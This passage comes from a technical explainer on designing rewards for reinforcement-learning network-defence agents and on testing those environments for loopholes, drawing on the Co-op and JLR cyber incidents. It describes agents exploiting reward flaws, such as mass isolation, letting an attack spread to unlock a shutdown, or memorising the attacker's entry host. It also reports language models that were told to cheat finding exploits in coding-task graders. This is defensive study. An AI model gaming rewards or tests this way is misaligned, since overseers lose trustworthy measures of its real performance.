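The Co-op, a British supermarket and services group, disconnected less of its network. Its executives described the attack to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On 25 April 2025, the attackers impersonated an employee and got that person's account reset. The security team locked accounts and restricted remote access. Nearly a week later, software in one zone of the network began trying to contact the attackers' website. The zone was making about 4,000 web connections a minute, and the team could not be sure of catching every harmful one, so it blocked all communication there. The block lasted about a week, while staff rebuilt roughly 40 key systems. Shops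 stayed open, but the depots went back to manual processes and the legal services business stopped taking new clients. The Co-op lost at least £206 million in revenue, according to the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* (2025), and The Independent reports an effect on earnings of around £80 million.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced on 2 September 2025 that it had proactively shut down its systems and that production was severely disrupted (JLR, *Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Its factories stopped for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations (Hallam, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, 2025).

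It is harder to establish what the shutdowns prevented. Blount said his company's response stopped the malware from spreading, but staff had halted the pipeline before anyone could know whether the malware would have reached the control network. JLR did not say in its statement what its shutdown prevented. The Co-op has the best evidence, because people who claimed to be the attackers told the BBC that the company disconnected just in time to stop them from deploying ransomware. Marks & Spencer, which was attacked around the same time, stopped online sales for six weeks and expected to lose £300 million. The comparison favours the Co-op's decision, but the businesses differ, and the Co-op discovered its attack earlier.

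### Telling a justified shutdown from an exploit

All three companies intended to reconnect. The ten-host example allows this too if the agent can bring hosts back online. Suppose it isolates all ten hosts on the first turn, checks one host a turn for ten turns, and then keeps only the compromised one offline for the remaining 60 turns. At 0.1 points per host per turn, it loses 16 points, 10 for the shutdown and 6 for the long isolation. The careful policy, which watches and then isolates one host, loses 14. But if the penalty for a successful attack is more than 50 points instead of 40, the temporary shutdown becomes the better policy, even with no cap and no flaw in the reward.

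In that example every episode contains an attack, so the agent is right to act before any alert. If only one episode in ten contained an attack, and there were no false alarms, shutting down at the start of every episode would beat the careful policy only if the agent lost more than 500 points for a successful attack. An agent trained entirely on networks under attack can therefore learn to ignore evidence that it would need in a real network.

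Mass isolation is an exploit only if the score understates the disruption it causes or the agent ignores the evidence. In Cybersec OpenEnv, the cap made the score understate the disruption, and the model acted before the first alert. By contrast, Colonial's staff had seen a ransom note, and the Co-op's team had watched the attack spread. Whether Colonial needed to stop the entire pipeline is still debatable, but it was responding to an actual attack.

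### Putting a price on an hour offline

A realistic disruption penalty has to measure lost work and successful attacks in the same unit. One way is to estimate both in money and then choose how much money a point represents. The penalty for a turn is then

h × (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …) / m

Here *h* is the length of a turn in hours, *vᵢ* is the value of the work that host *i* supports in a normal hour, and *m* is the money value of a point. The blocked activity, *bᵢ*, is the rate at which containment blocks legitimate requests to host *i*, divided by its usual request rate.

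Suppose a turn lasts ten minutes, a point represents £1,000, and an order server supports £6,000 of work an hour during the day. The agent loses 1 point for each daytime turn the server is isolated, but only 0.1 at night, when the server receives a tenth of its usual requests. If a successful attack would cost £2 million, the agent loses 2,000 points when one occurs. Isolating the server for three daytime hours loses 18 points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by more than 0.9 percentage points.

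Estimating *v* is difficult because a host's value depends on what else relies on it. The Co-op's legal staff all logged on through systems that the security team had locked, so their business suffered more than others. A host's value also depends on its location. The company gave priority to "lifeline" stores in places such as the Scottish islands, where customers have no other shop nearby. A penalty based on average sales would have given those stores little weight.

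Accounts from after an incident are of limited help in pricing disruption. The Co-op's £206 million of lost revenue is more than two and a half times its £80 million loss of earnings, and neither figure separates the damage done by the attackers from the effect of the disconnection. The facts are also in some dispute, as the executives told MPs that payment systems were unaffected, while the BBC reported payment problems.

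JLR (2025) reported a loss before tax and exceptional items of £485 million for the quarter in which its shutdown began, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. The company attributed this £883 million fall partly to US tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models. In its full-year results, JLR (2026) also cited difficulties in the Chinese market.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate is more than twice the swing in JLR's profits, which suggests that suppliers and other businesses bore much of the cost. A designer who used only JLR's accounts would miss those losses. But the estimate is too broad to use directly as a price for disconnection. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists incident response and rebuilding computer systems among the costs it includes, and a company might have to pay for both even if it never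 disconnected anything. Rowe's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber loss put at £2 billion* reports that the Centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, which could rise if the attack had damaged factory equipment.

A rough penalty for disruption can still be good enough. In the original ten-host example, where a successful attack loses 40 points, the careful policy beats both doing nothing and isolating everything for the whole episode at any penalty between 0.0125 and about 0.53 points per host per turn. A designer who chose 0.1 could be too low by a factor of five or too high by a factor of eight without changing that ranking. The penalty does change how much evidence the agent needs before isolating a host. To be worthwhile, a 60-turn isolation must have at least a 2% chance of stopping the attack at the bottom of the range and at least an 80% chance at the top.

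### Availability floors

A designer who cannot estimate the right penalty for disruption may find it easier to set a minimum level of service. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator originally built for training attackers, has a simple defender that wipes and reinstalls randomly chosen machines. The simulator does not let this defender reduce the network's availability below a set level, so the defender cannot lock the attacker out by reinstalling every machine at once.

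*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) added a defender that learns. The defender could reinstall machines, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services on a ten-node network. Its reward was the negative of the attacker's, with no penalty for disruption while availability stayed at 60% or above. If availability fell below 60%, the defender lost 5,000 points and the episode ended.

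This version of the floor works as a very large penalty that the agent has to learn to avoid. A defender that acted at random broke the floor after about 140 turns, and defenders needed at least 300,000 turns of training to stay above it consistently. The size of the penalty matters because breaking the floor also stops the attacker from scoring. One trained defender allowed an attacker 137.8 points on average over a full episode. If the penalty had been 100 points, shutting down the network as early as possible would have been a better policy than defending it.

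Ending the episode also hindered the attacker's learning when the researchers trained an attacker and a defender together. The inexperienced defender breached the floor so often that the attacker kept having to start again. After training, the attacker scored only 6 points even on an undefended network, so the defender's success against it was little evidence of skill. When the researchers kept the penalty but let episodes continue, the attacker scored 309.7 on an undefended network and 96.4 against the defender.

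A floor also leaves some disruption unpenalised. Suppose the ten-host example has no isolation penalty and the agent must keep 80% of hosts online. Isolating two hosts at random on the first turn stops a fifth of attacks and reduces the average loss from 40 points to 32. The agent can later swap one of them for a more suspicious host, but it never gains by bringing all ten hosts back online. In a company with 1,000 hosts, it would keep 200 offline at all times, even when there was no attack, and still comply with the rule.

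In CAGE 2, a floor that keeps 80% of hosts available would let an agent isolate two of the 13 hosts without penalty, and one could be the operational server. The agent would choose the hosts whose isolation hindered the attacker most, as it would if a penalty exempted the first few isolations. Weighting hosts by importance would improve the choice of hosts, but the agent could still isolate some without penalty. Penalising the isolations that the floor allows removes this exemption, because at 0.1 points per host per turn, isolating a host without evidence adds more to the penalty than it saves.

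### A limit that sets its own price

A *constrained Markov decision process* separates the goal from the limit. The agent tries to minimise the harm from attacks, *A*, while keeping average disruption, *D*, at or below a limit *d*. A common way to train it is to minimise

A + λ(D − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a price per unit of disruption. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

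new λ = λ + η(D − d), or 0 if this is negative

The price rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays under it. The step size, η, determines how quickly the price moves.

Suppose the designer of the ten-host example allows an average of 60 *host-turns* of isolation per episode. A host-turn is one host offline for one turn. The step size is 0.00001, and for simplicity the agent finds the best of three policies in every round. The table shows the loss from attacks plus λ times the host-turns used. It leaves out −λ*d*, which is the same for every policy.

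| Round | λ | Isolate everything | Watch, then isolate one host | Do nothing | Host-turns used by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 700 |
| 2 | 0.0064 | 4.48 | 8.38 | 40 | 700 |
| 3 | 0.0128 | 8.96 | 8.77 | 40 | 60 |

With no penalty per host-turn, the agent isolates everything and exceeds the limit by 640 host-turns, which raises the penalty by 0.0064. The same happens in round 2. In round 3, the careful policy becomes the best, and it uses exactly the 60 host-turns allowed, so the penalty stops changing. The result is an ordinary linear penalty, but the designer only had to choose an acceptable amount of downtime, which a manager can discuss more easily than points.

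The limit applies to the average, however, so an agent can occasionally isolate everything and still meet it. If the designer allows 100 host-turns, the careful policy leaves 40 unused. The price then drifts down until isolating everything becomes the best policy again, and jumps back up after the agent does so. The agent ends up isolating everything in one episode out of 16 and following the careful policy in the other 15, for an average of exactly 100 host-turns. This mixture reduces the average loss from attacks from 8 points to 7.5, which makes it the best available mixture under the limit, even though the agent chooses when to isolate everything without regard to the evidence. An agent with more policies to choose from might use the remaining 40 host-turns to isolate a second suspicious host, but the limit does not require it to.

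A disruption limit that is too tight can lead the agent to do nothing about an attack. With a limit of 30 host-turns, the best mixture of policies follows the careful policy in half of the episodes and ignores the attack in the other half.

### Forbidden actions

An *action mask* removes certain choices before the agent acts. Suppose the policy gives a 50% probability to isolating the payment server, 30% to isolating a laptop and 20% to monitoring. If the mask forbids isolating the server, the software sets that probability to zero and scales up the other two to 60% and 40%. The agent then cannot isolate the server, no matter how many points that would gain.

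Hicks and colleagues recommend masking actions that are impossible in the current state or beyond the agent's privileges, partly because trying them wastes training time. Masks can also enforce a minimum level of availability, for example by removing every isolation action once 20% of hosts are offline.

An experiment by Kunz and colleagues shows how using penalties for this purpose can go wrong. They trained attackers in software that replaced each invalid choice with a random valid action. When each invalid choice lost the attacker 1 point, it avoided the *connect* action altogether, because many versions of it were invalid, and scored 0. It scored 359 when invalid choices earned nothing instead. A defence agent that loses points for every forbidden isolation might similarly stop isolating anything.

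A mask blocks only the actions its designer lists. An agent barred from isolating the payment server might still stop its payment service or block its traffic, and cutting off a login system could also stop payments without touching the server. A rule about the result, such as "payments must keep working", covers all these actions, but the software has to predict what each action will do.

Satisfiability solvers, which test whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, were an early way to make such checks. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, used one on simulated industrial networks of 100 and 200 devices. The agent controlled intrusion detectors and set the level of suspicion at which it reinstalled a device. If the solver found that a proposed action broke a rule, the software blocked it,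 penalised the agent and made it choose again within the same turn. After each permitted action, the software checked a further set of rules and penalised any violation.

The attacker reached its goal in fewer than 1% of tests, and the checks made before each action raised the average reward by 17% to 70%. But these checks covered only the energy that detectors used and the minimum number of detectors per device. The software checked the loss from reinstalling healthy devices only after the disruption had happened. This may be unavoidable, because the agent in the simulation could confirm that a device was compromised only by reinstalling it. An agent can check in advance how many devices an action will take offline, but not whether the action is a false positive.

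### Asking a person

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that requiring a person to sign off on each action cancels out the benefit of the agent's speed. They suggest basing the agent's autonomy on the complexity of the action and the harm a mistake would do. An organisation might let an agent isolate a laptop by itself but require approval to isolate a server or more than five hosts.

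The delay does not always matter. Lohn and colleagues note that copying large files takes time and that attackers sometimes move slowly to avoid detection. Colonial had made stopping unusually easy by letting any employee halt work if they believed the safety of its systems was at risk. Even so, about 55 minutes passed between discovery of the ransom note and the start of the shutdown.

The wording of an approval rule can create a loophole. If an agent needs permission to isolate more than five hosts in an hour, it can isolate five every hour and have 40 offline by the end of an eight-hour day. Applying the threshold to the total number of hosts currently offline closes the loophole.

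### An attack that justifies breaking the limit

Suppose the alerts in the ten-host example point to an attack that would lose the defender 400 points, ten times the usual amount. The temporary shutdown still loses 16 points, while the careful policy now loses 86. The table compares what different rules allow. In every row, isolation loses 0.1 points per host per turn.

| Rule | What the agent does | Average loss |
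|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.1 per host per turn | Shuts down for ten turns | 16 |
| Average limit, with λ at 0.0128 | Shuts down for ten turns | 16 |
| 80% floor enforced on every turn | Watches, then isolates one host | 86 |
| Approval needed, with a five-turn wait | Shuts down once a person agrees | About 35 |

The third row slightly understates how well the floor can do, because the floor allows the agent to isolate two hosts. But isolating the second host would have to cut the share of attacks that get through from 20% to 1% to match the shutdown. A mask that forbids further isolation has the same problem. The loss in the last row assumes the attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each turn of waiting.

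An average limit is more flexible because the agent can exceed it in a bad episode and stay below it in others. The shutdown uses 160 host-turns. If one episode in ten needs a shutdown, the other nine can use about 49 host-turns each on average under a limit of 60. If severe attacks became common, the penalty for disruption would rise during further training, and the agent would start to ignore some smaller attacks.

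These figures favour a penalty for disruption over a fixed rule, but they assume that the alerts are genuine. If only a penalty restrained the agent, an attacker who could fake the signs of a severe attack could make it shut down the company at will. An 80% floor on running hosts would limit the shutdown to two hosts in ten. A fixed rule also limits disruption if the designer has set the penalty far too low. The best arrangement is probably a penalty for everyday decisions, a firm limit on what the agent can do alone, and a person who can lift that limit quickly.

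The limit can vary across a network. The Co-op had already divided its network into zones and kept its payment systems physically separate, so it could block all communication in one zone while its shops continued to trade. A single rule that 80% of hosts must stay connected might have prevented that block if the zone held more than a fifth of the company's hosts. Separate limits could let an agent disconnect an entire back-office zone while barring it from disconnecting the payment systems.

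Lohn and colleagues leave open whether an agent should receive more autonomy in exceptional circumstances. If the limit lifts automatically, for instance once the attacker holds three hosts, the agent may gain by letting the attack get that far. In the severe attack above, lifting the floor reduces the average loss from 86 points to 16, so an agent could increase its return by waiting for the third compromise if the wait adds less than 17.5 percentage points to the chance that the attack succeeds.

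## How is an environment tested for reward loopholes?

Testing for reward loopholes begins with the environment's rules and continues during and after training. A designer can work out some exploits from the rules alone, such as when the reward leads an agent to let an attack spread so that it can unlock a forbidden shutdown. Other exploits depend on bugs or on behaviour that appears only in a trained agent.

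Hicks and colleagues advise the designer to write down, before building anything, what the agent must protect, which services users need and what counts as success. The designer should then build the smallest version of the problem that keeps its main decisions. The written success criteria let the designer check an agent against something other than the reward. This advice comes from workshop discussions, not from experiments.

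### Score simple policies first

The quickest test needs no training. The designer writes a few fixed policies, runs them in the environment and checks that the intended policy scores best.

The table shows hypothetical results constructed from the ten-host example, not measured. The numbers are average losses, so lower is better. The random policy independently isolates each host with 50% probability on turn 1. The scripted analyst is the careful policy, which watches for 10 turns and then isolates one host.

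| Policy | Sound rules | Penalty capped at 0.15 | Attacker always enters at the first host | Episode ends when the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Isolate everything on turn 1 | 70 | 10.5 | 70 | 1 |
| Isolate the first host on turn 1 | 43 | 43 | 7 | 42.3 |
| Act at random | 55 | 30.5 | 55 | 36 |
| Scripted analyst | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9.3 |

The scripted analyst scores highest only under the sound rules. In the two environments where isolating everything scores highest, even deciding by coin flip scores better than doing nothing, which also suggests that the penalty for disruption is too small.

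The designer needs enough episodes to detect these differences. The analyst loses 6 points in some episodes and 46 in others. Over 20 episodes, its average therefore has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is as large as the gap between the analyst and mass isolation under the cap. Over 1,000 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

The same policies should also run against an idle attacker, where doing nothing ought to win. CAGE 2 includes this test, but it is easy to pass because any agent that never uses *restore* scores 0. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied the competition's first- and third-place agents. Both scored exactly 0 against the idle attacker and did nothing on nearly every turn.

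Simple policies can also show where an environment needs a rule to block a loophole. In CAGE 2, for example, the agent cannot restore the computer on which the attacker starts. Without this rule, an agent could restore that computer on turn 1, lose 1 point and shut the attacker out for good, provided the attacker had no other way in. This policy would have beaten the Apple team's best entry, which lost 11.5 points over 100 turns against the B-line attacker.

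The guard covers only the *restore* action. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) note in *CybORG++* that the foothold computer does not function as an ordinary user's machine, so isolating it would not interrupt anyone's work in the simulation. A designer who adds an *isolate* action should therefore rerun the simple policies and add one that isolates this computer on turn 1.

### Solve a small network exactly

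Simple policies can reveal only the exploits that the designer thought of. In a small enough network, a program can find the best policy by working backwards from the last turn.

Suppose the attacker holds one of two hosts and the agent earns 10 points for each compromised host it contains. On each turn, the agent can either wait or contain every compromised host, which ends the attack. If it waits, the attacker has a 50% chance of taking the second host.

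| Turns left | Contain now | Wait, then act as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 |

The designer presumably wanted the agent to contain the first host immediately, but the best policy waits for the attacker to take the second one. None of the five simple policies does this, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

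This method works only for small networks. If each host is either clean or compromised, and either online or offline, ten hosts have about a million possible states and twenty have about a trillion.

The program must also have no more information than the agent. In the ten-host example with the 0.15 cap, a program that can see where the attacker is will isolate that one host and lose 7 points. Isolating every host would lose 10.5 points, so the designer would wrongly conclude that the cap was harmless. But the agent does not know on turn 1 which host to isolate. Limiting the program to what the agent has seen makes the calculation much larger, because the program then has to track how likely each state is.

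### Vary the settings

Episode length can determine whether a reward favours the right policy. Under the 0.15 cap, isolating everything for *T* turns loses 0.15*T* points. If the careful policy always stops 80% of attacks, it loses 0.1(*T* − 10) + 8 points. Isolating everything therefore scores higher in any episode shorter than 140 turns, and a designer who tested only 200-turn episodes would miss the exploit.

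The organisers' baseline results for CAGE 2, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, show a change in ranking by average return against the Meander attacker.

| Policy | 30 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −39 | −268 | −972 |
| Act at random | −33 | −171 | −566 |
| Simple rule that only restores | −44 | −86 | −193 |
| Basic PPO agent | −7 | −12 | −22 |

Over 30 turns, the restoring rule did worse than doing nothing, and random actions did better than both. Meander explores slowly, so a short episode gives it little time to reach the operational server, and restoring probably lost more points than it saved. The PPO agent did much better at every length, so the reward did not favour idleness even in short episodes. But a designer who compared only the simple policies at 30 turns would have learned almost nothing about how they perform at 100.

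A very small test network can make a sound reward look exploitable. Without a cap, isolating both hosts in a two-host network for 70 turns loses 14 points, the same as the careful policy loses if it still stops 80% of attacks. The designer should also vary the penalties and check how far the chosen values are from those at which another policy would score best.

### Check the reward code

Some faults are easiest to find by reading the code. The designer can look for functions that cap a penalty, thresholds below which harm carries no penalty, bonuses the agent can collect twice, and conditions that end an episode early. The designer can also check whether the code penalises actions that the simulator never carries out, as happened with discarded restores in CAGE 4.

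A method from coding and science environments could automate part of this check. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) corrupted correct answers to 40 scientific tasks in known ways and ran the 780 results through the tasks' grading programs. Five of the 40 graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. Language models that Rajan had asked to cheat had not exploited any of those five.

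For a defence environment, the designer could record a good episode, add unnecessary isolations one at a time and check that the penalty rises each time. In the ten-host example with the 0.15 cap, adding a second host to the careful agent's 60-turn isolation raises the penalty by 3 points, but adding a third does not raise it further. This test would have revealed the cap without the designer having to train an agent or invent an exploit.

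Code can also fail to implement the intended rules. Emerson and colleagues found and corrected many bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator. It labelled one type of decoy as another, and the agent could not remove a third type. Some hosts resisted exploits that should have worked. The penalty for a compromised host was reliable only for certain types of exploit, and on some hosts the agent's observations often missed intrusions.

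The faulty penalty is the most serious bug for reward design. Decoys influence which exploits succeed, so training could favour decoys that steer the attacker towards an exploit that incurs no penalty. To find such a bug, the designer can compromise the same host with every available exploit and check that the penalty is the same each time.

Emerson and colleagues also rebuilt the environment as MiniCAGE and compared it with the original. They paired each of three simple defenders with each of two attackers and ran each pair for 500 episodes of 100 turns. The two simulators gave almost identical average returns. This comparison can reveal a mistake in either program, but not a bad rule that both share. The researchers believe their six pairs covered every combination of state and action, which seems unlikely, since one defender did nothing and the other two reacted with restores or decoys.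 MiniCAGE ran about 950 times as fast as the original when simulating 100 networks in parallel, which makes further testing faster.

### See when and where the agent acts

Training can reveal exploits that all of these checks miss. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of training language-model agents in many environments, describes audits carried out before training, but reports that "the real test came during training", when the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Designers should therefore keep inspecting episodes while training runs, and treat identical returns in every episode as a warning.

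Hicks and colleagues recommend recording what kinds of attack occur, where the defence agent acts and which actions it uses, in addition to counting compromised hosts.

Claypoole and colleagues ran 9,000 episodes with each of the two CAGE 2 agents and logged the true state of 12 hosts before every action. The winning agent, from Cardiff University, used *remove* for about 56% of its actions. *Remove* can work only on a host where the attacker has ordinary user access, and only about one remove in 200, or 0.26% of all the agent's actions, targeted such a host.

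These Remove actions were harmless in CAGE 2 because they carry no penalty. On a real network, repeatedly ending processes on healthy computers could interrupt people's work. The third-placed agent, Mindrake, used its spare turns to place decoys instead. The two agents had similar returns, and the attacker behaved similarly against both, so neither measure would have revealed this difference.

Between 65% and 70% of restores were on hosts where the attacker had only ordinary user access. Claypoole and colleagues call this overkill, because *remove* would have worked without a penalty, but the agent may have been cautious. Suppose it cannot tell what access the attacker has on an enterprise server, and the attacker has administrator access a third of the time. Restoring at once loses 1 point. Trying *remove* first loses nothing if it works and 2 points if it fails, one for the extra turn of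 access and one for the restore that follows, so the average loss is 0.67 points. But restoring at once is better on average if a failed *remove* has more than a 10% chance of leading to a turn of disruption on the operational server.

The evidence from CAGE 4 is less clear. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues trained teams of defence agents and compared their most common actions at each stage of an attack. The agents tended to act more forcefully once the attacker had access to a host. But they often kept analysing hosts where the attacker already had administrator access, and the researchers found no consistent link between the attacker's activity and the agents' responses.

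In Rigoni and colleagues' study, the agents behaved similarly under different reward schemes. The schemes mainly changed how agents shared the reward or added a bonus for exploring, so this result does not show that penalties have little effect. The analysis also left out the *sleep* action, so it can't show how often the agents chose not to act.

### Scramble the alerts and move the attacker

Logs record an agent's actions but not its reasons for choosing them. The designer can test whether the agent uses the alerts by scrambling or withholding them and checking whether its score falls.

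The next table is also constructed, using a ten-host environment with two faults, a cap of 0.15 and an attacker that always enters through the same host. In the scrambled test, the designer randomly swaps the host names on the alerts. Replaying alerts from another episode would not work, because those alerts would point to the same entry host.

| Agent | Normal loss | Loss with scrambled alerts | Loss with a new entry host | Host-turns offline |
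|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates everything on turn 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 700 |
| Isolates the usual entry host on turn 1 | 7 | 7 | 47 | 70 |
| Watches, then isolates one host | 14 | 42 | 14 | 60 |

The careful agent has the worst normal score, but it is the only one whose score falls when the alerts are scrambled. Moving the attacker's entry host exposes the agent that memorised it, but not the agent that isolates hosts en masse, because mass isolation works equally well wherever the attacker enters. The mass-isolating agent is easy to identify from its unchanged score with scrambled alerts and the 700 host-turns of offline time it causes.

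The designer needs both tests because an agent's score can depend on alerts even if the agent doesn't use them to find the attacker. For example, if the reward includes a bonus for confirmed containment, an agent that can identify the entry host without alerts may still wait for an alert to confirm the attack before isolating that host. Scrambling the alerts would then lower its score.

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of test in CAGE 2, partly to check whether the agents were really defending the network. An agent trained against Meander normally averaged about −18 over 100 turns. Its average fell to −781 when the researchers hid information about the attacker's access, not far from the −972 for doing nothing. Hiding information about scans lowered it to −45. The agent clearly depended on its observations, but blanking out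 part of an observation also gives it inputs it never saw in training, which could account for some of the fall. Scrambling avoids much of this problem because each alert still looks realistic.

Wolk and colleagues tested their agents on altered networks. The table shows the best entry's total return over six tests, which covered two attackers and three episode lengths.

| Network | Total return |
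|---|---|
| Original | −57 |
| Four office computers swapped | −166 |
| Two enterprise servers swapped | −172 |
| Extra routes for the attacker | −71 |

The simple restoring rule and the idle policy scored within a few percent of their original results, so the new networks were not much harder. The trained agent had relied on details of the original network, which is a serious weakness but not necessarily a reward exploit, because swapping hosts changes what the bits in the agent's observation mean.

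The researchers also tried a version of Meander that wasted turns attacking hosts it already held. The idle policy's return improved from −972 to −794, but the best entry's fell from −19 to −27. The best entry still did far better than any simple policy, so some of its skill carried over to the changed attacker.

An agent trained against one attacker may not defend well against another. In *Inroads*, an agent trained against B-line scored −13 against B-line and −270 against Meander. One trained against Meander scored −18 against Meander and lost only about 7 more points against B-line. Meander's behaviour is more varied, which probably forced the second agent to learn a broader defence.

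### Measure disruption separately and repeat the training

A designer should measure disruption separately, even if the reward already penalises it. Useful measures include host-turns offline, failed user requests and the number of healthy hosts the agent contained. OpenSec's evidence-gated action rate also shows how often the agent looked at evidence before acting. The ground truth score from the sparse-reward studies is less useful because it does not include the effect on users.

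CAGE 4 improves on CAGE 2 by penalising the agent when its actions stop simulated users from working. A designer still needs to count disruptions separately, because fewer successful attacks can offset more disruption in the total return. Claypoole and colleagues suggest that the penalty should depend on how many users an action affects and what kind of work they do, and the count could make the same distinctions.

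If the designer later adds one of these counts to the reward, the agent will optimise it. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one measure of disruption out of the reward.

All of these tests need several training runs with different random seeds. If one run in five ends in an exploit, a single run would miss it 80% of the time, five runs would all miss it 33% of the time, and a designer would need 14 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. The designer should also inspect each run separately, because the average score of 19 good agents and one that disconnects the whole network can still be respectable.

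### Measured detection rates

Few methods for finding reward hacking have measured error rates, and the available figures come from outside cyber defence. Shihab, Akter and Sharma built six automatic detectors and ran them on video games, simulated robots and navigation tasks (*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2025). Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3% involved hacking. Together, the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged did involve hacking.

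In 1,000 such episodes, the detectors would find 174 of 213 hacks and raise 48 false alarms. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, they would find 16 of 20 hacks and raise about 60 false alarms, so most flagged episodes would involve no hacking. The most useful detector compares the written reward with a separate measure of the true objective, so a designer who has not measured user disruption could not use it to find mass isolation.

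Shihab and colleagues also found 18.7% less hacking with dense rewards than with sparse ones, which conflicts with the workshop's preference for sparse rewards. More complex rewards increased hacking by 9.4%, which supports the workshop's advice to keep rewards simple. The conflict may arise because the tasks differ. The workshop's advice applies to networks that start clean, whereas the experiments used five custom environments unrelated to network defence. The paper also describes its data inconsistently. When it explains one of its comparison methods, it describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking.

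For language models, the usual approach is to ask a capable model to cheat and see whether it succeeds. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line agent tasks. Three models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 53% of the tasks in one widely used benchmark.

These rates depend heavily on the attacker. Rajan tested 49 programming tasks and counted a task as exploitable if its tests accepted a code change that behaved differently from the correct fix. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. Both models saw part of the correct fix, and without that help the newer model's rate was 32%. A failed attempt to cheat may therefore reflect the model's ability more than the absence of loopholes in the environment.

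Using another model to judge the results adds its own errors. Rajan asked a language model whether newly written tests would block known exploits, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked this way, 30 were wrong. The designer of a defence environment could ask a model to read the reward code and write a high-scoring policy that cuts users off, but should then run the policy and count the hosts it disconnects.

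A designer can also plant loopholes to see whether the tests find them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes that automatically record when an agent exploits them, so researchers do not have to rely on a judge. For cyber defence, a designer could make several faulty copies of an environment, one with a capped penalty, another with a fixed entry host and a third with a bonus the agent can collect repeatedly. Nobody appears to have published how often tests that use simple policies, scrambled alerts or moved entry hosts detect loopholes in cyber defence environments. A designer could measure this by running the tests on the faulty copies, and on a sound copy to count false alarms.
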